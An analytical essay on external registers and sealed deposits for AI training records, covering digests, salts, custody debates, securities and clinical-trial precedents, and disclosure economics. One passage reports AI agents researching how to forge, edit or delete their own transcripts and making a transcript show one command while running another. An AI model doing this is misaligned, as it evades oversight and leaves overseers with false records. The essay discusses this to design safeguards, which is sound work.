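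Nguyen and colleagues randomly choose which blocks of training to keep. After each pass through the data, the scientist deposits one root for all the checkpoints from that pass. A random number that nobody could have known before the deposit then selects the blocks to keep, and the scientist deletes the rest. Because the draw comes after the deposit, the scientist can't fake only the blocks that will be deleted. This cut checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17, though only on very small models.

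For Larkfield, keeping the checkpoints at the start and end of 20 stretches out of a thousand would mean storing at most 40 checkpoints, or 560 terabytes, which is 4% of the total. If the program read the gene sequences in the last tenth of the run, there is about an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 stretches comes from that period.

A developer could also record every update. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) write fingerprints of the parameters, optimizer state and data for each update into a signed chain, and rerun about 1% of the updates as a check. Training a model with 2 billion parameters this way took up to 19% longer. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, developers would probably accept a 1% overhead much more easily than a 20% one, and 19% of a frontier training budget is a lot of money. Daily deposits should cost far less, because Larkfield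 would only have to compute digests of files it was writing anyway.

### Guessable values and personal data

A digest hides a long file better than a short one, because the contents of a short file are easier to guess. Suppose Larkfield deposits a digest of its compute total, rounded to two significant figures. A rival could compute the digest of each of the few hundred plausible totals and find the match in less than a second, and would need at most two tries if the record were the answer to a yes-or-no question.

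The remedy is to mix in a random number, called a salt, before computing the digest, so that a rival without the salt can't test guesses. Reilly requires a salt of at least 128 bits for each field of a record and computes the digest from the field's name, salt and value. Because each field has its own salt, Larkfield could reveal the compute total to the regulator and keep the learning rate secret.

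However, if a digest's salt is lost, the digest can't be used to verify the file, even if the file survives. A company with something to hide could prevent verification by deleting only the 16-byte salt. The salts should therefore go into the sealed deposit, where they would take up very little space.

Salts also hinder people with a good reason to search the register. An author could search plain digests for a pirated copy of a book, but not salted ones. If the registrar held the salts, it could run the search on the author's behalf, but it could also guess Larkfield's short records.

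Even without readable content, the entries can reveal the order in which a company built and uploaded its files, as Birkholz and colleagues note. Fixed daily deposits mostly avoid this, but rivals could use a public list of announced runs to work out when to expect Larkfield's next model. The announcements would therefore have to stay confidential for a while.

Training data also contains names, addresses and private messages, and the people concerned may have a legal right to have them erased. That conflicts with a register from which nobody can delete anything. Reilly proposes keeping only salted digests in the register. When a company has to erase something, it destroys the text and the salt and records the erasure in a new entry. The digest stays, but nobody can connect it to the text any more.

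Reilly notes that this doesn't affect copies that other people already have. It is also unsettled whether the leftover digest complies with the law, and Reilly advises companies to keep fields likely to contain personal data out of the register.

A hash tree makes erasure easier. If Larkfield had deposited a single digest of its whole dataset, the digest would no longer match after one message was erased. With a tree, Larkfield can erase the message but keep the message's digest, and every other document still passes the check. Erasing a message from a sealed copy is harder, because the registrar can't see where the message is. If Larkfield encrypted the data in small batches, each with its own key, the key holders could destroy the key to the message's batch and lose only the other documents in that batch.

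### Records that outlast their encryption

SHA-256, the common digest formula, is about 25 years old, and mathematicians may find a weakness in it well within the 75 years that French notaries keep their originals.

If a formula starts to look weak, the registrar can stamp the old records again with a stronger formula, as long as it does so before anyone breaks the old one. The new stamp has to cover both the document and its old receipt, because someone who breaks the old formula could make a different document that fits the same receipt. Bayer and colleagues corrected an error in the 1991 paper on this point.

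For digest-only deposits, the registrar can't renew any stamps without Larkfield's help. Larkfield would have to read all 14 petabytes again, which would take one machine 162 days at a gigabyte per second, or a hundred machines less than two days. If Larkfield had deleted a file, it couldn't renew that file's stamp. Reilly proposes a simpler "bridging record", which ties the last entry under the old formula to the first entry under the new one. By Bayer and colleagues' argument, a bridging record would not protect the files behind the old digests.

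If a thief copies a sealed deposit today and the cipher fails in twenty years, the thief can read it then, even if the registrar has since re-encrypted its own copy. Most of Larkfield's trade secrets would be worthless by then, but exposing the private messages in its training data might still harm people. The registrar could limit the risk by destroying sealed deposits when the retention period ends.

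For very small records, Larkfield could split the file itself among the holders, as it would a key. Each share would be as large as the file, so this would be expensive for 53 terabytes of data but easy for a few megabytes of approvals. Nobody with too few shares could recover the file, even with future advances in computing.

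## What does an outside register add to logs the developer keeps?

Larkfield could prove without a registrar that its records existed by a certain date. Each evening it would compute the root of the day's hash tree and publish it in a newspaper, as Bayer and colleagues suggested for other documents. A year of these roots comes to less than 12 kilobytes. If proof of date is enough, Larkfield has no reason to pay an outside keeper.

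Whether it is enough depends on what the regulator needs from a record, such as the list of files that the training program loaded in the last weeks of the run. The regulator would want to know when Larkfield wrote the list (a sure date) and that nobody has edited it since (freedom from later change). It would want all such lists, including any that hurt Larkfield (completeness). The list must still exist two years later (survival), and the regulator must be able to get it even if Larkfield objects (availability to an opponent). The list should also match what the program actually read (truth).

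In the table, "yes" means an outsider can rely on the property without trusting Larkfield. The ratings are inferences from how each arrangement works, not measurements.

| Property | Ordinary own logs | Own logs with published digests | Digests held by a registrar | Full sealed deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure date | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom from later change | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
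| Completeness | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Survival | No | No | No | Yes, if the key still works |
| Availability to an opponent | No | No | Partly | Yes, under the agreed conditions |
| Truth | No | No | No | No |

The bottom row is the same throughout because every arrangement starts from what Larkfield wrote. Archivists distinguish making a record from keeping it. In *Archives as a Place*, Luciana Duranti ties a record's reliability to how its author made it, and its authenticity to how it was passed on and kept. A register can therefore protect a record's authenticity, but it can't make an unreliable record reliable.

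### The case for stopping at published digests

Ordinary logs can't prove when an entry was made or that it wasn't changed later, because Larkfield's administrators can set the clocks and edit the files. Publishing digests in a newspaper fixes both problems, because a backdated or edited list wouldn't match the printed digest.

A registrar who holds the digests does no better than a newspaper that prints them, and arguably does worse, because the newspaper can't quietly change the copies already in libraries. The one advantage of a sealed deposit is that a court could open it and read the original text, whereas a digest shows only that the file has changed.

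Publishing digests is enough for anyone who only wants to date the logs and detect alterations. A registrar would need staff, secure premises and funding, and its sealed files would give thieves another place to attack. This expense and risk are justified only if the registrar helps ensure that the records are complete, survive and remain available.

A date recorded promptly by an outside party is still very useful, as the history of executive pay in the United States shows. A stock option lets an executive buy a share later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. If the share price was $40 on 3 March and $50 on 31 March, a company that granted an option on 31 March but dated it 3 March would give the executive an extra $10 per share.

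Before August 2002, executives often didn't have to report a grant until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year. From 29 August they had two business days to report it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, used the change to test for backdating. A date picked with hindsight tends to fall at the bottom of a dip in the share price, so they looked for dips around grants to chief executives, after subtracting the movement that market-wide factors would predict. They left out grants made within a day of the anniversary of the previous year's grant, since a company can hardly backdate a grant it has scheduled in advance.

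| Grants to chief executives | Share price over the 30 trading days up to the grant | Share price over the 30 trading days after it |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies, January 2000 to August 2002 | −5.6% | +3.7% |
| Large companies, after the two-day rule | −1.0% | +1.0% |
| All companies after the rule, reported within one day | −0.4% | +0.3% |
| All companies after the rule, reported in two days | −1.2% | +1.9% |
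| All companies after the rule, reported in three days | −1.8% | +2.6% |
| All companies after the rule, reported later still | −3.1% | +7.3% |

About 80% of the pattern disappeared at the large companies. For grants that executives reported within a day, the remaining movements were too small to distinguish from chance. Heron and Lie conclude that backdating had produced most of the old pattern, and that some companies were still backdating grants.

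Another possible explanation is that investors were watching executives more closely because Enron and WorldCom had just collapsed. Heron and Lie accept that this may have contributed, but it would not explain why the dips remained deepest around the grants that executives reported late. But those executives chose to report late, and could have differed from the others in other ways.

Executives still missed the rule's deadline for 21% of the grants. Heron and Lie recommend enforcing the deadline and shortening it.

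The backdating study supports daily deposits of training records over monthly ones and gives a regulator reason to suspect late ones. But two professors could detect the backdating from outside because share prices are public, and a rewritten data list leaves no such trace. The study also doesn't show that anyone needs a custodian. The executives reported a date and a price to a public office, and publishing a digest of the paperwork in a newspaper would have fixed its date just as well.

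### Choosing which record to show

Published digests are much weaker evidence that Larkfield has handed over everything. In March, Larkfield could write two data lists, one with the gene-sequence folder and one without, and include both in that day's hash tree. Two years later, it could hand over the shorter list with a proof that matches the root in the newspaper. The proof would be valid, but it would not reveal that the other list exists.

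A registrar could prevent this by requiring a separate, labelled entry for the data list and accepting only one such entry per run each day. A gap in the numbering would also reveal a missing entry, much as the agents' message board revealed to the investigators at OpenAI that they lacked transcripts.

Larkfield could number and label its published digests in the same way. But somebody would have to write the rules, watch for gaps and ask Larkfield about them, which is most of a registrar's job.

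The registrar is still rated only "partly" because nobody can number a run that Larkfield never announced. A sealed deposit gets the same rating. Once it is opened, a court can check its contents against the manifest, but any file that Larkfield never deposited will still be missing. With ordinary logs, only Larkfield knows which records it has.

Medical researchers can similarly choose which outcome to emphasise after seeing the results. A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and a dozen other things, and one of them may improve by chance. Registers such as ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database run by the US government, require investigators to declare the main outcome in advance.

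In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large drug or dietary supplement trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of them registered beforehand, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all registered before publication, only 2 (8%) did.

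In 12 of those 25 later trials, the investigators reported a significant benefit on another cardiovascular measure. If they had been free to make that measure the main outcome, the success rate might have looked much like the old one.

The study can't establish that the register caused the whole drop, and Kaplan and Irvin say outright that they can't claim cause and effect. All of the later trials were registered in advance and none of the earlier ones were, so the effect of registration can't be separated from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin point out that ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials. They checked whether the later trials more often compared a drug with another effective drug, which would also make a benefit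 harder to find, but the share using a placebo had barely changed (60% before, 64% after).

Their list of trials suggests a further problem, because 12 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the register. The investigators in those 12 trials can't have registered them at the start, although they could still have done so before seeing the results.

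A register also contains only what people submit to it. *Registration of published randomized trials* pooled 19 studies covering 5,144 trials and found that the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to only 52% in 2015.

Entries can also stay incomplete. According to *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, ClinicalTrials.gov had results for only 36% of the completed trials from 2007, the year it opened its results database. Readers can at least see from an entry without results that the results are missing.

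Larkfield could register its safety tests in the same way, naming the tests and the passing scores before it runs them. It could not then run forty tests and report only the five best. But a trial register is useful because anyone can compare the plan with the published paper. If Larkfield deposited only a digest of its test plan, nobody could make that comparison until Larkfield handed over the plan. A test plan therefore belongs in an open deposit, or at least a sealed one.

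### Do records need a keeper outside their creator?

Only the sealed deposit gets a "yes" for survival, because it leaves a copy of the file with somebody besides Larkfield. A digest can't replace a deleted file. A registrar could occasionally ask to see a random file and check it against its digest, which might discourage quiet deletions but would not recover deleted files.

Archivists argued about this in the 1990s, when government offices began keeping records on computers. In a 1991 paper, David Bearman, a consultant on electronic records, called the idea of the archive as a storehouse "an indefensible bastion and a liability". Terry Eastwood's *Should Creating Agencies Keep Electronic Records Indefinitely?* sets out Bearman's case to rebut it.

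The economic part of that case is the most relevant to a registrar. Bearman argued that taking in electronic records cost an archive many times more than taking in paper. The archive would also have to keep converting the files as software changed, which the office that created them would do anyway when it upgraded its own systems. Since people could now consult records remotely, their location hardly mattered. He concluded that archivists should leave the records in place, set the rules and audit how the offices followed them.

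Duranti, by contrast, argues that officials answer for their actions through their records, so leaving the records with them creates a potential conflict of interest. Even if the officials are honest, other people will have grounds for suspicion, and no technology is secure enough to remove those grounds. Under Roman law, people deposited deeds in an archive, a public place, so that the deeds would stay uncorrupted.

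She adds that officials also have a right to hand over their records, because they have not finished accounting for what they did until they do so. An honest developer could likewise see a sealed deposit as a defence against later accusations.

Eastwood replied that Bearman had only moved the expense, since each office would need archivists, special equipment and storage of its own. He also doubted that busy managers would keep looking after files that had been useless to them for fifty or a hundred years.

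In *Journey to the End of the Night*, the archivist Adrian Cunningham points out a weakness in Duranti's position by asking why she trusts officials with records they are using but not with records they have finished with. He writes that, in practice, records are most at risk just before the transfer, when their owners remove whatever they would rather not pass on. He wants archivists to use well-designed computer systems to control records from creation, which would make custody a "non issue". But he agrees with Eastwood that the office that created the records cannot preserve them forever.

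Cunningham's objection would defeat a scheme in which Larkfield handed over all its records on the day of release, because Larkfield would have had the whole of training to tidy them. The objection is much weaker against daily deposits. A daily digest brings a record under outside control almost as soon as Larkfield creates it, and a sealed copy made the same day adds the custody that Duranti wanted.

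Australia tried something close to Bearman's plan. In 1996 its national archives adopted a policy of leaving digital records with the agencies that created them, under agreed rules, but in 2000 it dropped the policy and started to build its own digital store. Doig (2024) reports in *Post-Custodialism, Distributed Custody, and Big Data* that agencies must hand over records of permanent value within 15 years, but few digital records have arrived, and he presumes that the agencies still have them. The law also allows an agency to keep such records under a formal agreement, but none exists for digital records. Doig calls the result "post-custodial by default".

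Some of the agencies hold petabytes of data, as Larkfield would if it kept a thousand checkpoints. They told the archives they needed to keep their data themselves, and worried about the cost of extra copies and about inspectors visiting their premises. AI developers would presumably raise the same objections. Larkfield would probably not deposit its records unless someone enforced a duty to do so.

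By 2006 the two camps had moved closer together. In *Moments of Risk*, Bearman reports general agreement that trusted keepers and systems must always control records, though not on where those keepers and systems should be. He adds in a footnote that the University of Pittsburgh had lost its only copy of the documents from his side's main research project. The documents were recovered from outside copies on the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and on the websites of people connected with the project. A digest would not have brought them back, though one lost set of files doesn't settle the argument.

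Duranti and Eastwood wrote about public bodies, which must account to citizens for their actions for generations. Larkfield is a private company whose records might matter for ten years, so Eastwood's concern about tired managers applies less. The conflict of interest is at least as serious, because Larkfield risks a fine.

### The outside key to brokers' records

If only Larkfield has the logs, they may survive, but the regulator can see them only with Larkfield's cooperation or a court order. Publishing digests doesn't change that. A registrar's index would at least list the records by date and kind, so the regulator could ask a judge for a particular file. With a sealed deposit, the other key holders could open the file without Larkfield's help once the agreed conditions were met.

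For years, US securities law required a form of independent access to brokers' records. Under Rule 17a-4, which specifies the records brokers must keep and how, a broker that stored them electronically had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. If it kept some records only in electronic form, it also had to engage an outside firm that could download them. The firm had to promise regulators in writing to produce the records if the broker failed to.

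The outside firm had a means of accessing the records but no copy of its own. Under the rule, it would download the records once somebody had given it the storage medium. If the broker had destroyed the disks, the firm could not have produced the records.

In 2021 the SEC proposed to replace the outside firm with a senior officer of the broker. When it adopted the final rule, the SEC (2022) recalled earlier complaints that the outside-firm requirement was out of date and that outside access "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats". One commenter who defended the requirement argued that brokers cooperate more readily if they know regulators can get the records another way. Another defender, 17a-4, LLC, described how useful its meetings were to its clients, so it had an obvious interest in keeping the requirement.

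The SEC decided that a broker can still engage an outside firm or can instead name an executive officer, who may appoint up to two deputies and three technical specialists. The broker may also use storage that allows changes, as long as the system keeps a time-stamped trail of every edit and deletion from which someone can recreate the original. Larkfield could adopt such a system for its own logs, which would make them better than the ordinary logs in the table, but the regulator would still have to trust whoever ran it.

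Cloud companies had a different problem with the rule, which required anyone who held a broker's records to promise to produce them for regulators. The companies said they couldn't, because their customers encrypt the files. They can now promise instead to help as far as they are able and not to obstruct access. The SEC noted that a cloud company can still block a broker's access to its own records. A registrar with a sealed deposit could similarly lock everyone out of a file that it couldn't read.

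The law firm Goodwin (2022) expected SEC staff to keep asking brokers for their ordinary business records and to request the preserved original only when they thought they needed it. Similarly, the judge in the dispute between Morel and Vidal used the notary's original after the copies were found to differ.

The 2022 change is an awkward precedent for a register of training records. The regulator had required independent access for years, then made it optional, partly for security reasons that apply more strongly to a checkpoint than to most brokers' files.

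But the SEC was giving up less than an AI regulator would. Brokers must keep a long list of records and produce them promptly on request, and the other party to a trade usually has matching records. Larkfield has no clear duty to keep its raw training logs, and nobody else has its data lists. A sealed deposit also avoids part of the security objection, because the registrar would have only an encrypted file and one share of the key, whereas the brokers' outside firms could download readable client information.

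Larkfield would probably prefer to name one of its own executives, which is cheaper. That might work well for routine inspections, where the company has little reason to withhold anything. It would be a poor safeguard in the dispute over the gene sequences, because the executive would have to give the regulator a list that could get their own employer fined.

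## Where does the developer's incentive to alter or withhold break the comparison?

When Morel sold her farmhouse, the buyer, Vidal, was in the room. He was paying for the orchard, so he would have objected if the draft deed had left it out. Larkfield, the developer, would deposit its training records alone, and nobody present would lose money if the records were wrong.

### The missing counterparty

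Section 925 of the German Civil Code (*Title 2. Acquisition and loss of ownership of plots of land*) requires the seller and the buyer to declare the transfer of land in each other's presence, and allows any notary to receive the declaration. According to the federal government's guide for buyers, *Conditions and procedure for the acquisition of real estate*, the notary must advise both sides impartially, and a contract to sell land is void without a notarial deed.

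French law is similarly careful about gifts, where the recipient has little reason to complain. Article 931 of the Civil Code, quoted in a minister's written answer in the Assemblée nationale, makes a gift deed void unless the parties make it before a notary who keeps the original, though the courts accept some gifts made in other ways. A ruling by the Cour de cassation (1972) treats a gift deed as void if it names the recipient as present but lacks the recipient's signature.

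The people who might object to a wrong data list, such as the regulator or a copyright owner, would not be there when Larkfield deposited it, and might not know the run was under way. Larkfield might also gain from a flawed record, because an accurate one could get it fined. A developer can also skip the registrar and its model will work just as well, whereas a buyer's contract is void without a notary.

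A Danish tax experiment gives a rough idea of how much a second reporter matters. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* covers more than 40,000 taxpayers, half of whom the authorities picked at random for a thorough audit. The evasion rate was 0.3% for income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported to the government, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. The experiment didn't assign people to a kind of reporting, so part of the gap may come from differences in the income or the people. The gap is still very large, and nearly all of Larkfield's records are self-reported. The main exception is the cloud provider's billing data, but the provider wants to keep Larkfield as a customer.

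A notary's register is reliable mainly on the points where the parties' interests conflict, so having two parties is not enough to keep it accurate if both want the same false entry. German states tax land sales at 3.5% to 6.5% of the price. If a buyer and a seller agreed to leave €50,000 of the price out of the deed and pay it in cash, they could avoid up to €3,250 in tax, and neither would have a reason to tell the notary.

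### How a record can go wrong

A record can mislead the regulator in several ways, and a register helps with some much more than others.

| Failure | Example at Larkfield | What the register changes |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a record after deposit | A manager deletes the gene-sequence folder from the March data list when the regulator's first letter arrives | The list no longer matches its digest, and anyone who checks will notice |
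| Entering a false record | An engineer leaves the folder off the March list before depositing it | The false list matches its digest, but nobody can adapt it later |
| Omitting a run or a file | Larkfield deposits nothing about a second training run | A gap shows within an announced run, but an unannounced run leaves none |
| Never creating the record | A manager approves the folder in a conversation and nobody writes it down | A gap shows only if the rules require a written approval |

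Altering a deposited file would be foolish, but Larkfield could still claim to have lost it, unless the registrar held a sealed copy.

The register makes a false entry harder but doesn't prevent it. Someone would have to lie before knowing what other evidence would turn up, and then keep every later deposit consistent with the lie. An auditor might catch an inconsistency, but could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest of the four levels of assurance proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Brundage and colleagues find that the two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

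An omitted run is even harder to notice because there is no entry to question. Failing to create a record may not even be misconduct. If no rule requires approvals to be in writing, a manager who gives one orally has done nothing wrong.

So far, Larkfield's own staff have decided what the records contain. That changes if AI agents run the training jobs and write the logs, since an agent may pursue a goal the company never gave it. Wijk and colleagues found that during the Hugging Face incident, agents researched how to forge, edit or delete their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read them. The agents worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, though the forgeries were all on a small scale.

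OpenAI had nothing to gain from these forgeries, and a fine on a company does not directly deter its agents. It can only give the company a reason to control them, for instance by producing the logs on a separate system that the agents can't write to. Daily digests would reveal an agent's later changes to a log, but not that a log was false from the start. An honest developer might therefore want an outside register to protect it from its own AI systems, and in this respect its interests largely coincide with the regulator's.

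### When cheating pays

The economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime gives a simple test for deliberate failures. If a company cares only about money and isn't especially afraid of risk, misconduct pays when

gain > chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose hiding the gene sequences is worth $20 million to Larkfield because it avoids a delayed release, and discovery would cost it $50 million. Hiding them is profitable if the chance of detection is below 40%. Without a register, the chance that anyone notices an edited data list might be 10%, for an expected penalty of $5 million. With a deposited digest, it might be 90%, for an expected penalty of $45 million, more than twice the gain.

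For a run that Larkfield never announced, deposit might raise the chance of detection only from 10% to 12%, perhaps because an inspector notices something odd in the neighbouring entries. The expected penalty is then $6 million, and Larkfield still gains by hiding the run. At that rate of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $166 million to deter this. These figures are invented, but any plausible set would show the same difference between editing and omission.

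Even if detection were certain, the $1 million maximum fine under California's SB 53 could not by itself deter a violation worth more than that. Larkfield would also weigh lost customers and lawsuits, which may well cost it more than the fine.

The inequality also suggests that if a register makes editing risky but not omission, a dishonest developer will omit records instead of editing them. The number of edits that deposit stops would therefore overstate how much misconduct it prevents. But a developer can switch to omission only if it foresees the problem before the deposit. A manager who learns about the gene sequences two years after the March deposit can no longer leave them out.

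### Why silence might not pay

Larkfield might gain nothing by withholding a record if everyone assumed the worst about a company that stayed silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, makes this argument with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller attaches no label, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". Buyers likewise take a label promising at least six apples to mean exactly six, so the seller does best to state the true number.

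A regulator could reason the same way about a safety test. Suppose results run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the regulator at first assigns the average, 0.5, to every developer that doesn't publish. Developers with results above 0.5 publish them, so the unpublished results now range from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25. Developers above 0.25 then publish, and the average of the unpublished results falls again. Economists call this unravelling, and it continues until only a developer with the worst possible result has no reason to publish.

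Grossman assumes that sellers can't lie, that buyers can check a statement for free afterwards, and that buyers know the seller has the information. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has a fixed number of facts about a product and may conceal any of them. He notes that the buyer must also be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests studying a salesman whose number of facts varies and can't be checked, but leaves that case to others. The regulator faces that case if Larkfield doesn't number its records.

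### Hiding behind a record that may not exist

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't harm the business. One answer is that outsiders may not know whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Smith sets out this answer step by step in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

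Let x be the quality that Larkfield's record would show, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and let p be the chance that the record exists. If it exists, Larkfield chooses whether to show it. Larkfield will show the record if x is high and hide it if x is low, so at some threshold t it is indifferent.

The regulator knows that a silent developer is in one of two situations. Either it has no record, which has probability 1 − p, and its average quality is ½. Or it has a record below t and is hiding it, which has probability pt, and its average quality is t/2. The regulator's best estimate for a silent developer is the weighted average:

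[(1 − p) × ½ + pt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

A developer exactly at the threshold gets the same assessment whether it shows the record or hides it, so this estimate must equal t. Multiplying out gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0,

and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) ÷ [1 + √(1 − p)].

If p is 0.5, its square root is about 0.707, and t is 0.707 ÷ 1.707, or 0.41. The same formula gives the other columns in the table.

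| Chance that the record exists | Developer hides every result below | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Better record-keeping therefore helps only slowly. When the chance that a record exists rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of all developers hiding one barely changes (from 21% to 22%), because there are more records to hide. At 0.99, that share falls to 9%. To lower the threshold to 0.01, the record would have to exist in about 9,999 cases out of 10,000.

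The result depends on assuming that Larkfield can't forge the record, that showing it costs nothing, and that Larkfield wants only the best possible assessment. It also depends on assuming that the regulator knows p and reasons correctly, and that a developer without a record can't prove that it has none. The last assumption is that whether a record exists doesn't depend on how bad it would be. This is doubtful, because a company that expects a test to embarrass it may decide not to run it.

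Trade secrets violate the assumption that disclosure is free. Smith also covers models in which showing a record has a cost. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a company in such a model withholds any record whose quality is below twice that cost. If revealing its settings to competitors cost Larkfield 0.1 on the same scale, it would hide everything below 0.2, even if everyone knew the record existed. A confidential check by the registrar would lower that cost and give Larkfield less of an excuse to withhold. Bond and Zeng (2018) argue in *Silence is Safest* that silence can also be attractive when a company doesn't know what its audience wants. A long data list, for example, might reassure customers about quality but alarm copyright owners.

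People may also be less suspicious than these models assume. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, in which people with private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other side to react. A regulator with experience of AI companies would presumably be harder to fool than a participant in an experiment, but the public might not be.

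Smith notes, however, that managers often disclose bad news, more often than these models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for openness or fear a lawsuit. OpenAI's admission that it had missed early warnings about its agents may be an example.

A developer can also reveal that it withheld a record by producing it later. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) extends Dye's model to cases where investors learn bad news on their own. If managers then release information showing that things are better than investors feared, investors can tell that the managers had it all along. The regulator could draw the same conclusion if Larkfield said it had no idle-time logs and then produced some after seeing the estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

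### Numbers and nil returns

Compulsory serial numbers reduce the uncertainty that the manager in Dye's model exploits. If the register shows that Larkfield deposited data list number 212 on 14 March, Larkfield can't later claim that no list existed. The probability p that it had the list is then 1, so others can again infer from its silence that the contents are unfavourable.

Numbering the runs that Larkfield announces does not reveal unannounced ones. A rule in Spain's notarial regulation, published in the official gazette, BOE (1944), could help. Every January, notaries must hand over the registers due for the district archive. A notary with none to hand over must send a certificate saying so and giving the reason. In early March, the archivist reports anyone who did neither to the profession's regional board, which disciplines them. By 1 April, the board must send the government a list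 of the offenders and their penalties.

A similar rule for AI would attach the numbers to computing clusters instead of runs. The owner of every large cluster would file a return each day, even if no training took place. A company with a secret run would then have to sign a false return instead of just saying nothing. The run would be no easier to detect, but the person asked to sign might refuse, and if they did sign, prosecutors would have a definite false statement by a named person. An unregistered cluster would still escape unless the registrar had some technical way to find it.

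In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018) describe their earlier finding that a register showing only whether a company started a medical trial can't stop it from reporting selectively. A results database can, even a voluntary one, because a company with no result can use it to prove that it has none. The registrar should therefore ask developers to announce each training run and to file a statement on each kind of record, including those that don't exist.

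### Deposit as the price of something else

A law could require a developer to have a complete set of entries before releasing a model, much as a buyer of land needs the deed. The law couldn't void a model with missing entries, but it could keep that model off the market, and large customers could refuse to buy it. This would be a strong incentive for Larkfield, which needs to sell its model, but a weak one for a company that uses its models only internally. The rule also wouldn't cover abandoned runs unless a later model used them.

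German law has an exception that a register of training runs should not copy. If a contract to sell land lacks a notarial deed, it still becomes valid once the buyer is entered in the land register. This does little harm for land, because the ownership is now public and the buyer has what both sides agreed. But a training record deposited after release has lost most of its value, because Larkfield could have rewritten it at any time before the deposit. The register should therefore permanently treat such a record as late.

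A milder rule would offer legal protection instead of a ban. For instance, a court could presume that a developer's compute logs were accurate if the developer had deposited them daily, and leave the regulator to prove otherwise. That would greatly help an honest Larkfield, whose defence depends on logs of idle time that only it possesses. A developer with damaging records would decline the offer, and by Grossman's reasoning its refusal would suggest that its records were damaging. But if many honest developers also refused, because they worried about theft or expense, a refusal would be weaker evidence of dishonesty. The presumption would also have to be easy to rebut, or it would protect developers who carefully deposited false logs.

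### Counting silence against the developer

A court could also assume the worst whenever a record is missing. In the model, this sets the value of silence to 0, so no developer gains by hiding anything.

If the rule works perfectly, every developer with a record shows it, and the rule penalizes only developers that honestly have none. With p at 0.9, that is one developer in ten. The rule is therefore fair only for records that the developer had a clear duty to create and could easily have kept. A numbered index can define which records those are. If Larkfield deposited a digest of the March data list, had to keep the file for ten years and can't produce it after two, an adverse inference is reasonable even without proof that anyone destroyed it on purpose. American courts currently require such proof for lost electronic records, so allowing the inference would take a new statute.

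A heavier penalty, the other obvious remedy, doesn't always deter withholding in the way Becker's inequality suggests. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, compares disclosure duties to speed limits, which some motorists ignore after weighing the consequences. In his model of companies that sell shares, larger damages or better detection sometimes make them withhold more. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, finds the same for the seller of an asset. Buyers who expect to receive the damages will pay more for an asset whose seller has stayed silent, which makes silence more profitable. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024), in *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes*, reply with a setting in which greater liability does encourage disclosure.

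Dahm and colleagues find that when inspectors who are good at finding hidden evidence find none, the public trusts the company more, so the company gains more from anything it managed to hide. In their model, though, a higher fine always reduces selective reporting, so Larkfield's penalty should probably be a fine paid to the state, with any compensation for customers kept separate.

### People who know about the missing run

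Deposit barely changes the chance of detecting an unannounced run, so something else has to raise it, most likely reports from employees. Suppose 20 people know about the run and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 64%, which is above the 40% that would deter Larkfield in the earlier example. If only three people know, the chance is 14%. These figures are generous because they assume independence, and a team that trusts its managers might stay silent together. There will also be fewer witnesses if AI agents take over more of the work.

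Legal protection makes each person more likely to speak, though it can't make up for a lost career in a small industry. The register would help by giving them something specific to report. Larkfield's former employee could tell the regulator to open the data list for 14 March, or point out that the return for a certain day wrongly listed the cluster as idle. The regulator could check either claim without relying on one person's memory. To make such reports, staff would have to know what the company had deposited, so Larkfield should let them read the index.

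### Would staff write less down?

Lawyers and engineers could reasonably object that compulsory deposit would discourage people from creating the records it was meant to preserve. If every message about the training data goes to a registrar, people will discuss the gene sequences in that data in person instead of in writing. A manager might even cancel a test for dangerous biological knowledge to avoid having a bad result on record.

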